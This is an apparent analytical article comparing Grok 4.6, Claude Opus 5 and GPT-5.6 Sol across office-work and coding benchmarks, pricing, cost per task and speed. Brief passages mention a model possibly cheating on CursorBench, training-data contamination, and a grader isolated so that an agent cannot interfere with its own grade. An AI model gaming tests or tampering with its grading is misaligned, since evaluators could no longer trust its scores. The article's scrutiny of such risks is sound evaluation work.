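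Artificial Analysis designed AA-Briefcase to resemble longer projects. It has 91 tasks across four simulated business problems that each run for several weeks. Without internet access, the agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files, including chat logs, emails, interview transcripts and board papers. It then produces work such as a research report or presentation.

The final Elo score combines three kinds of grading. AI judges check each submission against a list of pass/fail requirements. They also compare pairs of submissions twice, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. To combine all three, Artificial Analysis turns the pass/fail results into imaginary head-to-head matches, so the win rates implied by these ratings are only approximate.

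Opus 5's lead is clearest here. At max effort it scored 1720, 143 points more than Grok 4.6. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also gives its scores at lower settings: 1693 at extra high, 1606 at high, 1470 at medium and 1223 at low. Opus 5 was still 29 points ahead when both models were set to high, although the two companies' high settings may not use the same amount of computation.

Most of Opus 5's gains came from better analysis and meeting more of the requirements. It was relatively weak on presentation, where Sol scored about 40 points higher. Grok's results were even across all three kinds of grading. A company that mainly wants attractive slides might choose a different model from one that wants a careful market analysis.

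On AA-Briefcase, Grok 4.6 beat Sol by 75 points, three times its margin on GDPval-AA v2. This is good evidence that Grok is better than Sol at this kind of work, because the AA-Briefcase tasks are private. A company can train a model on tasks similar to GDPval's public ones, but it knows much less about the tasks in AA-Briefcase. If Grok's lead on GDPval had come from that kind of training, it should have shrunk on the private test. Grok 4.5 had scored only 1313 on AA-Briefcase, so most of the improvement was new in Grok 4.6.

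### τ³-Banking and the tie on the Agentic Index

In τ³-Banking, from the AI company Sierra, the model plays a customer support agent at a financial firm, and another AI model plays the customer. The agent has to find the right rule among about 700 policy documents and make the correct changes to the account, such as opening a dispute or issuing a provisional credit. Software checks the resulting database, so the agent fails the task if the account is wrong, even if the conversation was polite and convincing.

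Each model attempts all 97 tasks five times. Grok 4.6 succeeded in 50.7% of attempts, second to Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max with 51.3%. The gap is about three attempts out of 485, and both models failed almost half the time. Artificial Analysis places Grok in the top two, so Opus 5 and Sol must have scored lower, but its launch article doesn't give the margins. Grok's win over Opus 5 is useful evidence because the scoring doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

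The banking result may help explain why Grok 4.6 tied with Opus 5 on the Agentic Index, the ranking Musk shared on August 20. The publisher's August home page describes the index as measuring tool use, planning, autonomy and complex problem solving. Grok on its high setting and Opus 5 on max both scored 59, ahead of Fable 5 and Sol. If the index uses the same agent tests as the Intelligence Index, which seems likely, Grok's lead in banking offset some of Opus 5's lead on GDPval-AA v2.

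This is Grok's best result against Opus 5 on any of the broad rankings. 24/7 Wall St. called the Agentic Index the benchmark that "enterprise buyers now use to pick agent vendors", but it named no buyers. A tie in whole numbers puts Grok 4.6 in the same class as Opus 5 for agent work, but it doesn't show that Grok outperforms Opus 5.

### APEX-Agents

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests work in investment banking, management consulting and law. The agent works in a simulated office with files and software tools, and passes a task only if it meets every item on the grading list. According to SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 passed 57.5% of tasks, Sol 56.7% and Fable 5 59.2%.

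The public version has 480 tasks, so Grok leads Sol by about four tasks and trails Fable 5 by about eight. Neither gap is large enough to show which model is better. Opus 5 appears to have no published score, so this test can't confirm or refute the claim that Grok outperforms it.

### Why did Sol score 2.5% on Harvey LAB?

Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, launched its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May. Blockchain News (2026) reported that LAB has more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 grading criteria. Each task has about 62 criteria on average, and a model must meet all of them to pass.

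SpaceXAI reported 15.8% for Grok 4.6, 11.3% for Fable 5 and 2.5% for Sol. Harvey (2026) published the same figure for Sol when it added the model to its product in July, so the low score is probably not a mistake. Sol scored 92.7% on BigLaw Bench, an older Harvey test with more forgiving grading.

The all-or-nothing rule explains much of the contrast. Suppose that a model meets each criterion with probability p, and that the criteria are independent of each other. Its chance of passing a task with 62 criteria is then p^62:

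| Chance of meeting one criterion | Chance of passing the task |
| --- | --- |
| 94.2% | 2.5% |
| 96.5% | 11% |
| 97.1% | 16% |

So Sol could be only about three percentage points worse than Grok 4.6 on each criterion and still pass one-sixth as many tasks. The true difference could be larger or smaller, because the criteria are not independent: an agent that misses a key document will fail several at once. For this reason, Artificial Analysis later added near-pass scores to its own version of the test, which count tasks where a model missed one or two criteria.

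The rule doesn't explain why Sol did so much worse than the others under the same grading. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, had the same problem, passing 2.1% in May, when Claude Opus 4.7 led with 7.1%. OpenAI's models may write shorter documents that leave out minor points, but that is a guess. Whatever the cause, the weakness seems to be real and to predate SpaceXAI's table.

This result matters to a lawyer choosing between Grok 4.6 and Sol for unsupervised drafting, but LAB is less useful as a measure of general ability. In November, Meta's Muse Ember tied for second place with 25% on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a leaderboard for a revised version of LAB. Muse Ember is a cheap model that Artificial Analysis rates level with Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

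### What SpaceXAI left out of its launch table

SpaceXAI's launch table has ten rows: the Intelligence Index, four office-work tests and five programming tests. It compares Grok 4.6 with Sol and Fable 5, and the results differ a lot by type of work:

| Type of test | Grok 4.6 against Sol | Grok 4.6 against Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence Index | 1 tie | 1 loss |
| Office work | 4 wins | 3 wins, 1 loss |
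| Programming | 2 wins, 2 losses, 1 missing | 5 losses |
| Total | 6 wins, 1 tie, 2 losses | 3 wins, 7 losses |

In SpaceXAI's own results, Grok 4.6 beat Sol and lost to Fable 5 on most tests. Its three wins over Fable 5 were all in office work, and two were by 12 and 3 Elo points, margins so small that each model would be expected to win about half of their head-to-head comparisons.

Counting rows is crude because it treats a win of less than one percentage point on APEX-Agents the same as a large loss elsewhere. It also counts GDPval-AA v2 twice, once in its own row and once as a fifth of the Intelligence Index. The count is still a useful check on SpaceXAI, because a company trying to hide every weakness would not have published a table in which its model loses to Fable 5 seven times.

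Leaving out Opus 5 is harder to defend. The table's index scores for Fable 5 (62) and Sol (61) were first published by Artificial Analysis on August 6, in an update that ranked Opus 5 first with 63. SpaceXAI may have chosen its comparison models before Opus 5 came out on July 24, and Fable 5 was a reasonable choice then. But adding a column for Opus 5 would have taken little work, at least for the three tests that Artificial Analysis runs.

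SpaceXAI bolded the best score in each row of its table, and Grok 4.6 had three of them: GDPval-AA v2, AA-Briefcase and Harvey LAB. Grok would not have had the best score in the first two if the table had included Opus 5.

SpaceXAI treated the rivals it did include more fairly. It says in its note that it used the best self-reported or public result for each one, which should favor the rivals if anything, but scores in the same row may come from different testers using different harnesses. SpaceXAI also didn't always follow this rule. Harvey had announced a LAB score of 13.3% for Fable 5 in June, according to Backlist (2026), a site that collects company announcements, but the table lists 11.3%. SpaceXAI labeled that row "Vals", so it may have preferred to use one tester's scores. Grok's 15.8% is higher than either figure.

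Axios compared Grok 4.6 with the same two rivals that SpaceXAI did, and reported that it was essentially even with Sol on the Intelligence Index and just behind Fable 5. Axios did not mention that Opus 5 was ahead of all three.

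## Which model is best at programming?

Claude Opus 5 is probably the best of the three at programming. It leads on the hardest terminal tasks, on a test from the Ruby on Rails project and on the newer version of CursorBench, although GPT-5.6 Sol beats it on a test of long software engineering tasks. Grok 4.6 came first on CursorBench 3.2, the result Musk promoted, but it led by less than a point, and SpaceX owns the test's maker. Grok also trails Sol on most tests from other organizations.

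### What CursorBench measures

Cursor builds the test from its own engineers' work. When an engineer asks an AI agent for a change and later submits the finished code, a tool called Cursor Blame links the code to the request, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026). The test uses the request as the task and the engineer's code as the reference answer.

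The requests are short but call for large changes. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives their median length as 390 characters, compared with medians of 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks it examined. The median reference answer changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines on two versions of SWE-bench, a well-known public test built mostly from bug reports.

In one task, an engineer complains that a job reported failure after three attempts, even though the second and third had succeeded. The agent gets the complaint, a pointer to some code and a folder of logs that also contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in a build tool, which makes the program store the first error and raise it again later. An agent that reads only the code it was pointed to is unlikely to find the bug. Another task consists of an error trace and the word "fix", according to Anthropic's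 *Working at the frontier*.

Cursor runs every model inside its own product. An AI grader assesses the result, so a solution can count as correct even if it differs from the engineer's. Cursor averages the scores over several runs of the tasks. Version 3.1 added bug finding, planning and code review, and version 3.2 added problems on following instructions and using advanced tools.

CursorBench therefore measures how well a model works in Cursor, which may differ from how well it works elsewhere. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability* cites a test on which Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, scored 42% in one harness and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. CursorBench results are thus more useful to someone who already uses Cursor than to someone choosing between Claude Code and Grok Build.

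### How effort settings change the order

The table Musk shared gave each model's score at its highest setting. Grok 4.6 scored 70.8%, Opus 5 scored 70.0% and Sol scored 67.2%. Cursor lists the same figures for the two rivals on its own leaderboard, along with their scores at lower settings:

| Reasoning effort | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | — | 64.3% | 60.0% |
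| High | 69.9% | 66.7% | 63.5% |
| Extra high | 70.8% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| Max | no such setting | 70.0% | 67.2% |

Grok's score at high effort, which comes from SpaceXAI's launch table, was 0.1 points below Opus 5's score at max. Grok took first place only at its extra high setting, which was new in Grok 4.6.

The table also supports a better argument for Grok than the one Musk made. Grok at high effort beat Opus 5 at its default setting, high, by about 3 points, and Sol at its default, medium, by about 10. A Cursor user who leaves both rivals on their defaults would see a larger gap than Musk's table shows.

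However, models don't do equal amounts of work at settings with the same name. In Cursor's table for the later CursorBench 4.0, the average number of tokens per task at high effort was about 16,000 for Sol, 41,000 for Grok and 61,000 for Opus 5. Sol reached Grok's figure only at its max setting. Comparing Grok at high with Sol at max, as SpaceXAI did, therefore didn't handicap Grok much, at least on this kind of task. Token counts are only a rough guide to computation, because a larger model does more work for each token.

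### Is a 0.8-point lead larger than chance?

Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, noted in May that Cursor had not disclosed how many tasks CursorBench contains. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate the margin of error, but they can estimate it reasonably well by assuming a number of tasks.

Suppose there are 300 tasks, and the two models get the same result, pass or fail, on 240 of them. Only the other 60 affect the gap between their scores. A lead of 0.8 points is 2.4 tasks out of 300, so Grok would have solved about 31 of those 60 and Opus 5 about 29. That is no more reason to think Grok is better than 31 heads in 60 flips is to think a coin is biased.

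The standard error of the gap is

√(0.2 / 300) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

so the 95% margin is about 5 points either way. Two equally good models would end up at least 0.8 points apart about three-quarters of the time. With 1,000 tasks the standard error would still be 1.4 points, and it would take about 12,000 tasks for a lead this small to stand out from chance.

These numbers depend on a guess about how often the models disagree, but no plausible guess makes 0.8 points a clear win. Cursor's repeated passes reduce the luck in each attempt, but not the luck in which tasks Cursor picked. Cursor warns that small differences in scores may not be statistically meaningful.

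Grok's 3.6-point lead over Sol is more informative. Under the same assumptions, two equally good models would score that far apart about one time in six. So CursorBench 3.2 is modest evidence that Grok 4.6 is better than Sol in Cursor, and almost no evidence about whether it is better than Opus 5.

### Cursor's conflict of interest

Cursor belongs to SpaceX and supplied training data for Grok. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained that model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which record how developers work and how agents use software tools. Grok 4.6 builds on Grok 4.5, and its model card mentions supplemental training on records of work in Cursor. That training probably helped Grok 4.6 on CursorBench.

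In a footnote to the Grok 4.5 announcement, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's own codebase. CursorBench uses tasks from Cursor engineers' sessions, many of which presumably involve that codebase. A model trained on the code can locate the relevant parts more easily, even if it has not seen the answers. Cursor said it did not know how much this raised Grok 4.5's score.

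Cursor handled the mistake fairly well. It left CursorBench out of the Grok 4.5 launch, put an asterisk next to the model on the leaderboard and removed the data for future models. SpaceXAI was less careful and included Grok 4.5's CursorBench score of 66.7% in its launch table for Grok 4.6 with no warning.

Whether Grok 4.6 kept any of the advantage depends on when the snapshot entered training. If the snapshot was in the pretraining data and Grok 4.6 started from the same pretrained model, removing it from the data later would not undo its effect on the model. If it was only in Grok 4.5's supplemental training, Grok 4.6 could be unaffected. Cursor's statement about "future models" suggests it considers Grok 4.6 unaffected, but the companies have not published enough detail for anyone else to check.

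Cursor also protects against bias by keeping the tasks private, replacing them regularly, running all the models through the same product, and publishing results at every effort level. When Claude Fable 5 scored suspiciously well, Cursor's evaluation team read records of the model's work and concluded that it had not cheated. There doesn't seem to be a public account of a similar check on Grok 4.6. Anthropic, whose model had just set the record, called Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model.

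That neutrality is now harder to maintain. IDC (2026), a market research firm, reported in September that Cursor would lose access to future OpenAI models and that SpaceX had a stronger incentive to combine Cursor with Grok. By December, Cursor's leaderboard still had no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.6.

Training a model for Cursor probably improves its CursorBench score more than its general programming ability, even if no one is dishonest. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, an earlier coding model that Cursor released in May, placed third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent coding benchmarks. On CursorBench, it came first when every model ran at its default setting. Opus 4.7 beat it 64.8% to 63.2% when Cursor included higher settings, so Cursor has been willing to publish a table that its own model does not lead.

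### Cursor's next version reversed the result

Cursor soon replaced version 3.2 with CursorBench 4.0, which added longer problems, including investigations, large edits and the management of running jobs. On this version Opus 5 scored 46.6% at max effort, Sol scored 41.7% at max and Grok 4.6 scored 41.4% at extra high. Grok went from 0.8 points ahead of Opus 5 on version 3.2 to 5.2 points behind on version 4.0, though both versions tested the models in the same product.

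LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), a page on a benchmark-tracking site, dates its first record of these scores to September 10. Anyone who cited CursorBench in October as proof that Grok 4.6 beats both rivals would have been using an outdated version.

Harder tasks may not be the only reason for the change. Cursor tested Opus 5 and Sol on version 3.2 by late July and added Grok 4.6 in August. It continually improves its product, and according to LLMReference, it has attributed part of a later Claude model's score to such improvements. If Cursor also improved its product between July and August, Grok 4.6 would have benefited on version 3.2 and its rivals would not. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but a very small improvement would be enough to explain a 0.8-point lead.

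The order of Grok and Sol is less stable. On CursorBench 4.1, for which Cursor gave agents more time and changed the instruction-following problems, Grok 4.6 scored 44.3% and Sol 40.9%. Cursor's December table no longer includes Opus 5. Across the three versions, Grok is slightly better than Sol in Cursor, scoring higher on two and 0.3 points lower on the other.

### Tests from other organizations

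The scores below are for Grok 4.6 at high effort and its rivals at max effort, except for Agents on Rails, which used default settings. A dash means the source of the Grok score gave no figure for Opus 5.

| Test | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 65.9% | 72.7% | 68.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 26% | 34.6% | 43.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.3% | 37.3% | — |
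| FrontierCode 1.1 (Extended) | 61.3% | 60.6% | — |
| Agents on Rails | 83% | 84% | 92% |

Artificial Analysis also has a Coding Agent Index, but there don't seem to be published scores on it for all three models.

DeepSWE is a particularly useful check on CursorBench because it removes any advantage Grok gets from Cursor's tools. It has 113 long tasks for 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. The company Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, says that every model uses the same harness, has no internet access and attempts the full set four times. For each task, a hand-written program checks whether the software behaves correctly, regardless of how the model wrote it.

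Sol came first of the three, and The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* lists Opus 5 about four points below it. SpaceXAI rounds Sol's score up to 73%, which puts Sol about 7 points ahead of Grok. The standard error of the gap between two models is 4.2 points, again assuming that they disagree on 20% of the 113 tasks. Sol's lead over Grok is probably real, but the 3 points between Opus 5 and Grok could easily be luck.

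Grok might have scored higher at extra high effort, but the difference is unlikely to have closed the gap with Sol. On CursorBench 3.2 and 4.0, moving from high to extra high raised its score by only about one point.

### Grok falls behind on harder terminal tasks

Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the version that counts toward the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis described this score as in line with the leading models. But a benchmark is little help in determining which model is best when the top models all pass more than four-fifths of its tasks.

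The benchmark's developers made version 3.0 harder for this reason. Terminal-Bench gives the example of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on version 3.0. Grok 4.5 narrowly beat Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 but lost to it on version 3.0.

Version 3.0 has 74 tasks in seven domains. Agents may use the internet but are instructed not to search for solutions to the specific task. The finished work can be a database, a chip design, a mathematical proof or a musical score, so the test covers much more than ordinary programming. Software checks the results in a separate container (an isolated computing environment), which makes it harder for an agent to interfere with its own grade.

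Opus 5 leads by a wide margin on this test. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports a score of 43.5%. The Decoder reports 43.3% on "Frontier-Bench v0.1", which seems to be an earlier name for the same test, since Sol and Opus 4.8 have identical scores on both. Opus 5 passed the equivalent of 13 more of the 74 tasks than Grok did, which is very unlikely to be luck. Sol's lead over Grok is less certain because it was only about 6 tasks.

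Terminal-Bench's sponsorship does not convincingly explain a gap of this size. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sponsor the benchmark, and SpaceXAI is not listed as a sponsor. But more than 100 people contributed or reviewed tasks, and SpaceXAI chose to publish Grok's result itself.

Grok did even worse on the multi-hour tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Sol scored almost twice as high. These figures come from Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, and Cursor had a strong incentive to make Grok look good. It also had some reason to show Grok 4.6 doing badly, since it was selling the successor, but it is unlikely to have wanted to make Sol look better than it was.

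### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code can pass its tests and still be hard to read or include changes that nobody requested. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's work.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some requirements, such as correct behavior or staying within the scope of the request, are "blockers", and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. The others, such as readability, add to the score according to their weight.

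One task is to make a single function print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function but used it only for the first line of each long warning, and sent the remaining lines to the same place without it. The program's output was correct, but if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line of each long warning would go to the new place and the rest to the old one. The maintainer rejected the solution for this reason.

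Grok 4.6 scored 0.7 points higher than Sol on the updated version, or about one task in 150, so they effectively tied. SpaceXAI reported only the Extended set, which contains all 150 tasks, including the easiest. Lu and colleagues also define harder sets of 100 and 50 tasks, on which scores drop sharply. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Grok's and Sol's scores on the hardest tasks would be a more informative comparison.

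### The Ruby on Rails test

The most independent comparison comes from the project behind Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites. The project makes no AI models, and it tested all three under the same rules within a week of Grok 4.6's release. Each model attempted 21 tasks three times, and hidden tests checked the code.

*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports that Opus 5 completed 58 of 63 runs and Grok 4.6 completed 52. Sol's 84% corresponds to 53 runs, one more than Grok. Kryukov and Petrov estimate that each score has about 5 points of noise, because three attempts at the same task are not independent. Grok and Sol are therefore level, while Opus 5's lead of almost 10 points over Grok is probably real.

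Every model ran at its maker's default effort setting. Sol's default is medium, at which it scored 7 points lower on CursorBench 3.2 than at max, so it might well have beaten Grok more clearly at a higher setting. But many programmers use the default settings, and the result is a fair guide for them.

The test covers one application with a fairly simple setup, so it is weak evidence of how models perform in other programming languages or on very large systems. But the project has published the full record of every run, including each command and code change, so outsiders can check its verdicts, which they can't do with CursorBench.

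### What each model does well

Grok 4.6 is strongest on everyday work in Cursor, where a developer makes a short request and the agent changes several files. It gets weaker relative to its rivals as jobs get longer. Between CursorBench 3.2 and 4.0, Grok's best score fell by 29 points, Sol's by 26 and Opus 5's by 23. Results on the two harder versions of Terminal-Bench fit the same pattern.

This is a little surprising, because SpaceXAI promoted Grok 4.6 for long-running work, and it beats Sol on long office projects. The weakness seems to be specific to long technical jobs. SpaceXAI and Cursor apparently noticed this too. For Grok 4.7, they used a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning weighted toward problems that take many hours. Cursor says the new model checks its work more carefully.

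SpaceXAI also says Grok 4.6 is especially good at turning a rough product idea into a working first version. None of the tests above measures this well, since they mostly involve changing existing software or solving a defined problem. The claim may be true, but it rests on the company's own impressions.

Sol's best result is on DeepSWE, where it must make long changes to unfamiliar projects and a program checks how the code behaves. When it wrote tests in the Rails trial, it usually wrote them before the code, which many programmers will like. In nearly 80% of their failures, GPT-5.6 models found the right files but made the wrong fix, so a reviewer should look hardest at the logic of the change. Kryukov and Petrov call this pattern a hint, because each model failed only a handful of times.

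Opus 5 is the best choice for the hardest jobs, but it tends to write too much. Its code changes in the Rails trial were 1.65 times as long as the median for the same task, and it added more comments to the application code than any other model. A higher effort setting can make this worse. In an example from The Decoder, Opus 5 fixed a problem at low effort by changing one character, but at extra high effort it also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code. The benchmark used in that example counts unrequested changes as errors.

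Opus 5 did better on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at high effort than at max, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, because at max it spent longer on each attempt and could fit fewer attempts within the time limit. Anthropic recommends high effort for programming, so a comparison that always uses max will sometimes understate how good Opus 5 is.

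## Does Grok 4.6 come first once price and speed count?

Grok 4.6 comes first only for some buyers. When it came out, it cost less per task than Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but Opus 5 scored higher on the Intelligence Index and Sol was faster. Whether Grok was "objectively #1" on intelligence, speed and cost together depends on how much a buyer cares about each. OpenAI cut Sol's price nine days later, which probably ended Grok's cost advantage over Sol on general work, but Grok stayed cheaper than Sol for programming in Cursor.

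### What each company charges

Developers pay one price for input tokens, which include the request, any files and the record of earlier steps. They pay a higher price for output tokens, which include the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

| Price per million tokens | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol at launch | GPT-5.6 Sol from August 21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New input | $2.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
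| Cached input | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| Output | $6.00 | $25.00 | $30.00 | $20.00 |

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI promised Sol's lower prices at least through November 21, so they applied throughout October. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) linked the cut to growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese models.

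Suppose an agent reads 500,000 input tokens over a whole job and writes 20,000 output tokens, with no caching:

Grok 4.6: 0.5 × $2 + 0.02 × $6 = $1.12

Claude Opus 5: 0.5 × $5 + 0.02 × $25 = $3.00

GPT-5.6 Sol at launch: 0.5 × $5 + 0.02 × $30 = $3.10

The price cut lowered Sol's bill to $2.40, which is still more than twice Grok's. The example assumes that the agent spreads its reading over many short requests. SpaceXAI charges different rates for requests above 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens.

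Price comparisons that leave out caching make Grok look better than it is. An agent usually sends the whole record of its work back to the model at every step, so most of its input is text the model has already processed. Providers keep that text in a cache and charge much less to read it again. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI kept Grok 4.5's main prices but raised the price of cached input from $0.30 to $0.50 per million tokens, as Artificial Analysis noted at launch. Cached input costs the same for Opus 5 and now costs less for Sol.

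If 90% of the input in the example comes from the cache, Grok's bill is about $0.45, Opus 5's is $1.04 and Sol's is $0.83 at the reduced prices. The Opus 5 and Sol figures include the 25% surcharge that Anthropic and OpenAI add for storing new input. With caching, Opus 5 costs 2.3 times as much as Grok, compared with 2.7 times without it. The same job would have cost about $0.36 at Grok 4.5's cached price, so the pricing SpaceXAI calls "unchanged" is roughly 25% higher for this kind of work.

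### Why cost per task is a better measure

Token prices don't show how many tokens a model needs. The companies also split text into tokens differently, as Artificial Analysis points out in its methodology, so a million tokens isn't the same amount of text for each model.

To find the cost per task, a tester counts the tokens a model used on a benchmark, applies the prices for each type and divides by the number of tasks. Artificial Analysis then weights the benchmarks as it does in the Intelligence Index. The table shows Grok at high effort on the index and at extra high on CursorBench, with both rivals at max:

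| Average cost per task | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence Index, versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 | $0.84 | $2.03 | $1.04 |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.3 | $1.86 | $5.86 | $1.99 |
| CursorBench 3.2 | $2.81 | $8.23 | $5.69 |
| CursorBench 4.0 | $6.10 | $11.95 | $8.23 |
| CursorBench 4.1 | $5.26 | — | $7.60 |

Grok's output price was 80% below Sol's at launch, but its cost per task on the index was only 19% lower. Sol made up much of the difference by using fewer output tokens. It used about 15,000 per task in July, fewer than most models of similar intelligence, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026).

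The figures in the top row aren't perfectly comparable. Artificial Analysis measured Sol and Opus 5 in July, then changed its method in a way that slightly raised cost estimates before measuring Grok in August. The figures for Sol and Opus 5 are therefore a little low compared with Grok's.

Sol's price cut matters much more. From August 21, every type of token was 20% to 33% cheaper, so the work that cost $1.04 in July would have cost $0.69 to $0.83. Allowing for the change in method, Sol then cost about as much as Grok or less, and had the same score.

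The results for version 4.3 of the index, which Artificial Analysis calculated with Sol's reduced prices, support the same conclusion. This version has longer tasks, so every model costs more. In Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, Grok at high effort and Sol at extra high both score 44, but Sol costs $1.18 per task, 37% less than Grok. SpaceXAI compared Grok with Sol at max at launch, which leaves out this cheaper setting.

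### Grok is a better deal in Cursor

Musk's best evidence on cost is CursorBench 3.2, where Grok had the top score by less than a point and cost about a third as much as Opus 5 and half as much as Sol. Even with a full one-third discount, Sol would have cost about $3.79 per task, a dollar more than Grok.

Lower effort settings don't put the rivals ahead of Grok on this version. Cursor's *Spend less and ship more with your models* lists Opus 5 at $3.91 on high and $2.55 on low. Only the low setting is cheaper than Grok at extra high, and it scored 8 points lower. Sol at high cost $2.79, almost exactly the same as Grok, and scored more than 7 points lower.

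Grok also did well against Sol on CursorBench 4.1, where Cursor lists a higher-scoring, cheaper Grok setting for every Sol setting except low. One likely reason is that Grok needs fewer steps, with 62 per task at extra high against 100 for Sol at max. If Grok needs fewer steps because it was trained on Cursor data, the saving would be smaller in other products.

Opus 5 is more competitive on CursorBench 4.0. Cursor lists Opus at its low setting as scoring 40.7% for $4.87 per task, and Grok at its high setting as scoring 40.4% for $5.20. A programmer could therefore get about the same quality from Opus, the supposedly more expensive model, for slightly less money.

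### Fewer turns on long office projects

On AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, Grok took about 53 turns per task and Opus 5 at max took about 103. Grok also used only a quarter as many input tokens. Those two facts fit together. If each turn adds the same amount of text, a, and the agent sends the whole record back every time, the total input after n turns is

a × n(n + 1) / 2

That gives 1,431a for 53 turns and 5,356a for 103 turns, so Grok would need about 27% as much input as Opus 5. Its saving probably comes from finishing in fewer turns rather than from handling less text in each one.

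Artificial Analysis describes this as an advantage for a model that "reaches a comparable answer" in half the turns, but Opus 5's work at max effort was clearly better than Grok's. Opus 5 at high effort is a fairer comparison because it scored only slightly higher than Grok. It took 76 turns, and Grok still needed about 30% fewer.

Opus 5's extra work is expensive. Artificial Analysis found that each task cost $17.79 and took 36 minutes at the max setting, and cost $10.41 and took 26 minutes at high. There doesn't seem to be a published cost for Grok on this test, but it should be much lower. Both companies charge the same rate for cached input, so Grok's bill for rereading old text would be about a quarter of Opus 5's at max.

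### Is Grok 4.6 fast?

Grok 4.6's output speed is about average among the three models. Artificial Analysis measures output speed in tokens per second, and it counts every model's output in one company's tokens so that the results are comparable. These readings come from its comparison pages for versions 4.1.1 and 4.3 of the index, with Grok set to high and its rivals set to max. A range means the pages give different readings.

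| Measure | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output speed, tokens per second | 53–59 | 54 | 65–74 |
| Minutes per task, Intelligence Index 4.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 6.6–7.5 |
| Seconds before the answer starts | 41 | 63 | 99–130 |

Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Luna* lists the lower speed reading for Grok, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Grok 4.3* lists the highest for Sol. Speeds change over time, perhaps because a provider adds machines or has fewer customers. In later readings, Sol was still the fastest at 102 tokens per second, followed by Opus 5 at 77 and Grok at 76.

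For an agent, time per task matters more than output speed. Grok and Opus 5 write at about the same rate, but Opus 5 at max effort writes more, so it takes longer to finish. Grok does best on the wait before an answer starts, which a person asking single questions would notice. Most of that wait is reasoning time, though, and Opus 5 at high effort starts answering after only 18 seconds.

Effort settings can change which model comes first. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 at medium effort scores 45 and takes 5.2 minutes per task. That is one point more than Grok at high effort, in about half the time, for $2.19 instead of $1.86. Someone waiting for the result might well pay the extra 33 cents to save about five minutes.

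SpaceXAI also sells a faster variant of Grok 4.6 at twice the price. Its launch post doesn't say how fast this variant is, and there don't seem to be independent measurements. If it uses the same number of tokens and the cached price also doubles, it would cost about $1.68 per task on the August index, more than Sol cost even before the price cut. OpenAI also charges a premium for its Fast mode.

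### Which models are on the Pareto frontier?

At launch, Grok matched Sol's index score for less money, so Sol at max was no longer on the Pareto frontier of intelligence and cost. Opus 5 stayed on the frontier because neither rival matched its score. Artificial Analysis also placed Grok on the frontier for every agent test in the index.

Musk's ranking included speed, and Sol was the fastest of the three models. Opus 5 had the highest score and Grok was the cheapest, so no model beat another on all three measures.

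After OpenAI cut Sol's price, most of Grok's settings fell off the frontier. On version 4.3 of the index, the settings of these three models that remain on the frontier of score and cost are:

| Model and effort setting | Index score | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 34 | $0.26 |
| Grok 4.6, low | 35 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 39 | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 42 | $0.81 |
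| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 44 | $1.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 47 | $1.99 |
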